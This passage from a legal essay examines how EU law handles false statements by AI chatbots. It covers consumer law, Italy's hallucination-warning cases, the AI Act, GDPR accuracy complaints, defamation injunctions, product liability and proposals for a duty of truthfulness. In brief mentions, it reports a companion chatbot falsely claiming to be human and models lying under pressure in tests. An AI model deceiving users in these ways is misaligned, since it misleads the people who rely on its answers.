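The UCPD protects only consumers, and it covers only practices directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product. A general assistant that invents a dose of fever medicine is not selling the medicine, though one could argue that every answer is part of the service its provider supplies. But the directive concerns false information about a product and decisions about buying, keeping or paying for it, so it is a poor fit for the father's decision about a dose. It fits what the provider tells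 people about the assistant much better, and Italy has tested this use of consumer law.

### Italy's cases on hallucination warnings

In June 2025, the Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. According to ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on “Hallucinations”*, the authority suspected them of failing to warn users clearly that the chatbot can give inaccurate, misleading or invented answers. The missing warning could itself mislead consumers, because people who know about the problem may choose another service or check what they read. The authority therefore did not have to show that any particular answer was false.

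The authority closed the case after the companies offered binding commitments, Reuters reported on 5 January (*Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'*, 2026). DeepSeek agreed to place a permanent banner in Italian below the box where users type, telling them to always verify the answers. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out its commitments, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers.

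By April 2026, the authority had closed similar cases against the French company Mistral and the Turkish operator of NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots. According to the Italian Competition Authority (2026), all three companies agreed to show permanent warnings below the chat window and to inform people better before they register or pay. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, although, according to the commitments, current technology cannot prevent them entirely. The authority made no finding of infringement in any of the cases and, according to PPC Land (2026), imposed no fines.

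The cases ended without a finding, so they do not establish that a missing warning breaches the UCPD. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* nevertheless describes them as a benchmark for adequate warnings, and other providers would be sensible to copy the banners. But the remedy is modest, because Italian users will still receive much the same false answers, now with a warning, if DeepSeek's investments bring little improvement.

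A banner would also do little to protect a company that misinforms people about its own products, because UPC could not defend itself by saying that Szabó could have checked the date.

### Labels, accuracy and the code of practice

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers must design their systems to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must label deep fakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. A breach requires neither harm nor intent to deceive.

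None of these duties concerns whether the content is true. A chatbot that falsely tells a customer "I am an AI system, and the state guarantees this bond fund" has made the disclosure Article 50 requires but still misled her about her savings. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) also point out that labelling a text as artificial gives readers no information about its accuracy.

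Article 50 does help with one kind of false statement, an AI's claim to be human. A companion chatbot that insists it is a real woman contradicts the information its provider must give, so the provider probably breaches the article even if a small notice elsewhere on the screen mentions AI. An authority would not need to prove that anyone travelled to meet the chatbot or came to harm.

The European Commission says in paragraph 71 of the Guidelines that visible labels reduce the risk of deception, but it confirms in footnote 63 that a labelled system can still breach the ban. A company that labels its chatbot therefore complies with the Act's labelling rule and can cite the label in its defence if it is accused of breaching the ban. For companies that breach both rules by deceiving people with an unlabelled deep fake, the Commission reminds authorities of the principle that nobody should be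 punished twice for the same conduct.

Article 15 comes closer to a duty of truthfulness. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life, and it requires providers to state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. An AI research tool for judges that invents precedents could breach this rule even before a judge relies on one. But an "appropriate" level of accuracy still allows some errors, most chatbots are not high-risk systems, and the duty does not apply to some high-risk chatbots until August 2028.

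The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, helps them show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always examine. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. The code describes manipulation as a strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, for instance through deception or personalised targeting. It mainly covers manipulation of large populations and of people who make high-stakes decisions.

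Signatories to the code therefore have to check whether a model could run a convincing campaign of lies before an election, but not whether it might mislead one saver about one fund, unless that error points to a larger problem. The AI Office supervises these duties, and the code gives the saver no right to compensation.

### False statements about people

Sometimes the victim of a false statement is the person it describes. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025), ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that a court had convicted him of killing two of his sons and trying to kill a third, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. Holmen feared that someone else might believe this, but he knew it was untrue and did not base any decision on it, so the ban on deceptive AI would hardly help him.

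The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) suits Holmen's case better. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase false data. A person can complain without having suffered serious harm or showing intent by the company. An organisation can also complain on the person's behalf, as noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, did for Holmen on 20 March 2025. noyb asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model so that it stops producing inaccurate results.

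OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A noyb lawyer quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre replied that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that it may all be untrue. If data protection authorities agree, the kind of banner that ended the Italian consumer cases will not be enough when a chatbot makes claims about people.

It is harder to say what correction would mean for a language model. A clerk can correct a wrong date of birth in a customer database, but a language model has no such entry to change. An earlier complaint by noyb, from 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. The same article reports that ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen, which noyb attributes to the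 chatbot's internet access. That protects him in practice, but it does not settle whether OpenAI met its duty of accuracy or whether the story could return.

Neither complaint appears to have led to a decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission is now the lead authority for Holmen's complaint, which noyb lists as pending, with the last recorded update on 30 June 2025. According to noyb's page on the older complaint, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, that complaint reached a complaint-handling unit of the Irish authority in January 2025 and was still pending about 19 months after noyb filed it.

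OpenAI's move to Ireland may explain part of the delay. It set up an Irish company in February 2024, and under the GDPR the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The Cross-Border Data Forum points out that the move may also have caused older proceedings elsewhere to be taken over or paused. It found only one European data protection authority, Italy's, that had published a final decision on ChatGPT's first months on the market.

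National courts can act faster. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok had falsely written that the German campaign group Campact, which is funded by donations, received taxpayers' money. The court held xAI responsible for the statement even though a machine had written it. An interim order is only weak authority for other cases, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on a chatbot's false statement yet.

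The Hamburg order fits an older line of German case law. Wachter and colleagues describe a 2013 judgment by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Google's autocomplete function. When people typed a businessman's name, Google suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology", though he had no real link to either. The suggestions reflected what other users had searched for, but the court treated them as Google's own content because Google's program had produced them and users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name.

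That reasoning applies even more readily to a chatbot, which answers in full sentences. But the court did not require Google to check every suggestion in advance. Google had to act once the businessman had reported the problem, and then prevent similar violations. A chatbot's provider might get the same chance to correct a first mistake. The judgment protects people's reputations, so it would not help a user who received a false answer about medicine.

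### When a false answer causes injury

A person seeking compensation for an injury has to rely on liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or meant to deceive anyone.

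The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. The family of a runner who died after following a chatbot's advice could therefore claim under it, but the bank's customer could not use it to recover her savings.

A manufacturer could object that a false answer is information, which the directive's recitals exclude from the concept of a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the older directive, the Court of Justice similarly held that wrong advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction.

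The comparison with a chatbot is imperfect because the advice had nothing to do with the paper it was printed on, whereas producing answers is a chatbot's whole function. An injured user could argue that the defect is in the software, which invents doses and has no filter to stop them, and that the false answer is only the result. This seems the better view, since manufacturers of AI systems could otherwise avoid liability for their products' most obvious danger. A court could still follow *Krone*, so injured users cannot count on winning.

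Authorities can also act under product safety law before anyone gets hurt. The European Commission mentions the General Product Safety Regulation, which requires consumer products to be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use and takes mental health into account. An authority could use it against a talking toy that tells children they can swallow button batteries, without having to show that the toy deployed a deceptive technique.

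The main rules differ as follows:

| Rule | Trigger | Harm required | Intent required | Who can invoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A deceptive technique that distorts a decision | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Disputed, but not on the Commission's reading | Authorities, after a complaint by anyone or on their own initiative |
| UCPD | A trader's misleading information that is likely to change a consumer's decision about a product | None | No | Authorities, consumer organisations, competitors and consumers |
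| AI Act, Article 50 | A missing notice or label | None | No | Authorities, as for Article 5 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Inadequate accuracy of a high-risk system | None | No | Authorities, as for Article 5 |
| GDPR, accuracy | False personal data | None for a complaint, but damage for compensation | No, but a fine requires intent or negligence | The person concerned, an organisation acting for them, and authorities |
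| Product Liability Directive | A defective product | Injury, or damage to private property or data | No | The injured person |

### Proposals for a general duty of truthfulness

Some false statements fall outside all these rules. Suppose a student asks a general assistant about the causes of the First World War, and the fluent answer exaggerates one theory and cites a book that does not exist. She has not been sold anything or injured, and the answer does not describe a living person. Wachter and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute call such output "careless speech": confident, plausible text with small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or hidden bias. They worry less about glaring hallucinations, which people may notice, than about millions of small errors that gradually damage science, education and public debate.

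A search of EU law and European human rights law for a duty to tell the truth found only scattered ones. Journalists must try to provide reliable information, advertisers must not mislead, researchers must report honestly, and archives must keep accurate records. Many of these duties bind states or particular professions, so they do not easily extend to the company behind a chatbot. The European Court of Human Rights has also declined to arbitrate historical truth.

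Wachter and colleagues think newer digital laws do not fill the gap. The AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to make their output truthful. The Digital Services Act mainly covers services that carry other people's content, whereas a language model writes its own. They also doubted that a draft AI Liability Directive would help, because victims would have struggled to prove fault, causation and a concrete harm. The Commission withdrew that draft in 2025.

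Wachter and colleagues argue convincingly that no general duty exists, but they may underestimate consumer law. They discuss the UCPD as a set of rules on advertising and think it is unlikely to extend to language models in general. But UPC gave Szabó the wrong date in reply to a customer question, not in an advertisement, and many company chatbots answer such questions. For these chatbots, the directive comes close to imposing a duty to give correct information about the company's products, so the gap that Wachter and colleagues describe mainly concerns general assistants.

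To close it, they propose a legal duty to minimise careless speech for providers of both general and specialised language models. Providers would have to align their models better with established facts, use diverse and representative sources, and report publicly on how they do this. On contentious topics, they would have to involve the people affected. In a University of Oxford statement (2024), Wachter argues that current incentives favour limiting companies' liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful. The Italian banners partly support her argument, since adding a warning costs much less than fixing a model.

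Wachter and colleagues argue that the public interest can justify such a duty even if it restricts the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The Court of Justice has, for instance, allowed a ban on marketing wine as "easily digestible" to protect public health. Wachter and colleagues compare careless speech to environmental damage, which also builds up slowly and harms everyone a little. But they admit that existing case law would not easily support the comparison, because the courts have so far accepted only more tangible dangers as grounds for restrictions.

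The proposal also raises the question of who decides what is true. A government that could fine companies for untrue answers might use that power to punish answers it dislikes. Wachter and colleagues respond that no single body, public or private, should decide what is true. The duty they propose covers how a provider chooses its sources, tests its model and deals with disagreement. This reduces the danger, although somebody would still have to decide whether a provider's process was good enough.

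The process is also less useful for simple facts. Several perspectives help explain what caused a war, but whether the state guarantees a bond fund has one correct answer, and diverse sources could even make the chatbot's answer less clear. Better sources also might not stop a model from lying under pressure, as many did in tests by Ren and colleagues. A duty aimed at users' trust would therefore have to cover honesty as well as accuracy.

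### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law for online services. It held a public consultation in the second half of 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The consultation covered manipulative website design, addictive features, unfair personalisation and influencer marketing, among other things. A general duty for language models to be truthful was not a main topic.

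The new act could still matter for chatbots, for example if it set rules for AI systems that advise consumers or made it easier to prove that a personalised conversation misled someone. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to any proposal, and companies usually get a transition period after that. Consumers who complain about a chatbot's false answer in the next few years will therefore mostly have to rely on the 2005 directive.
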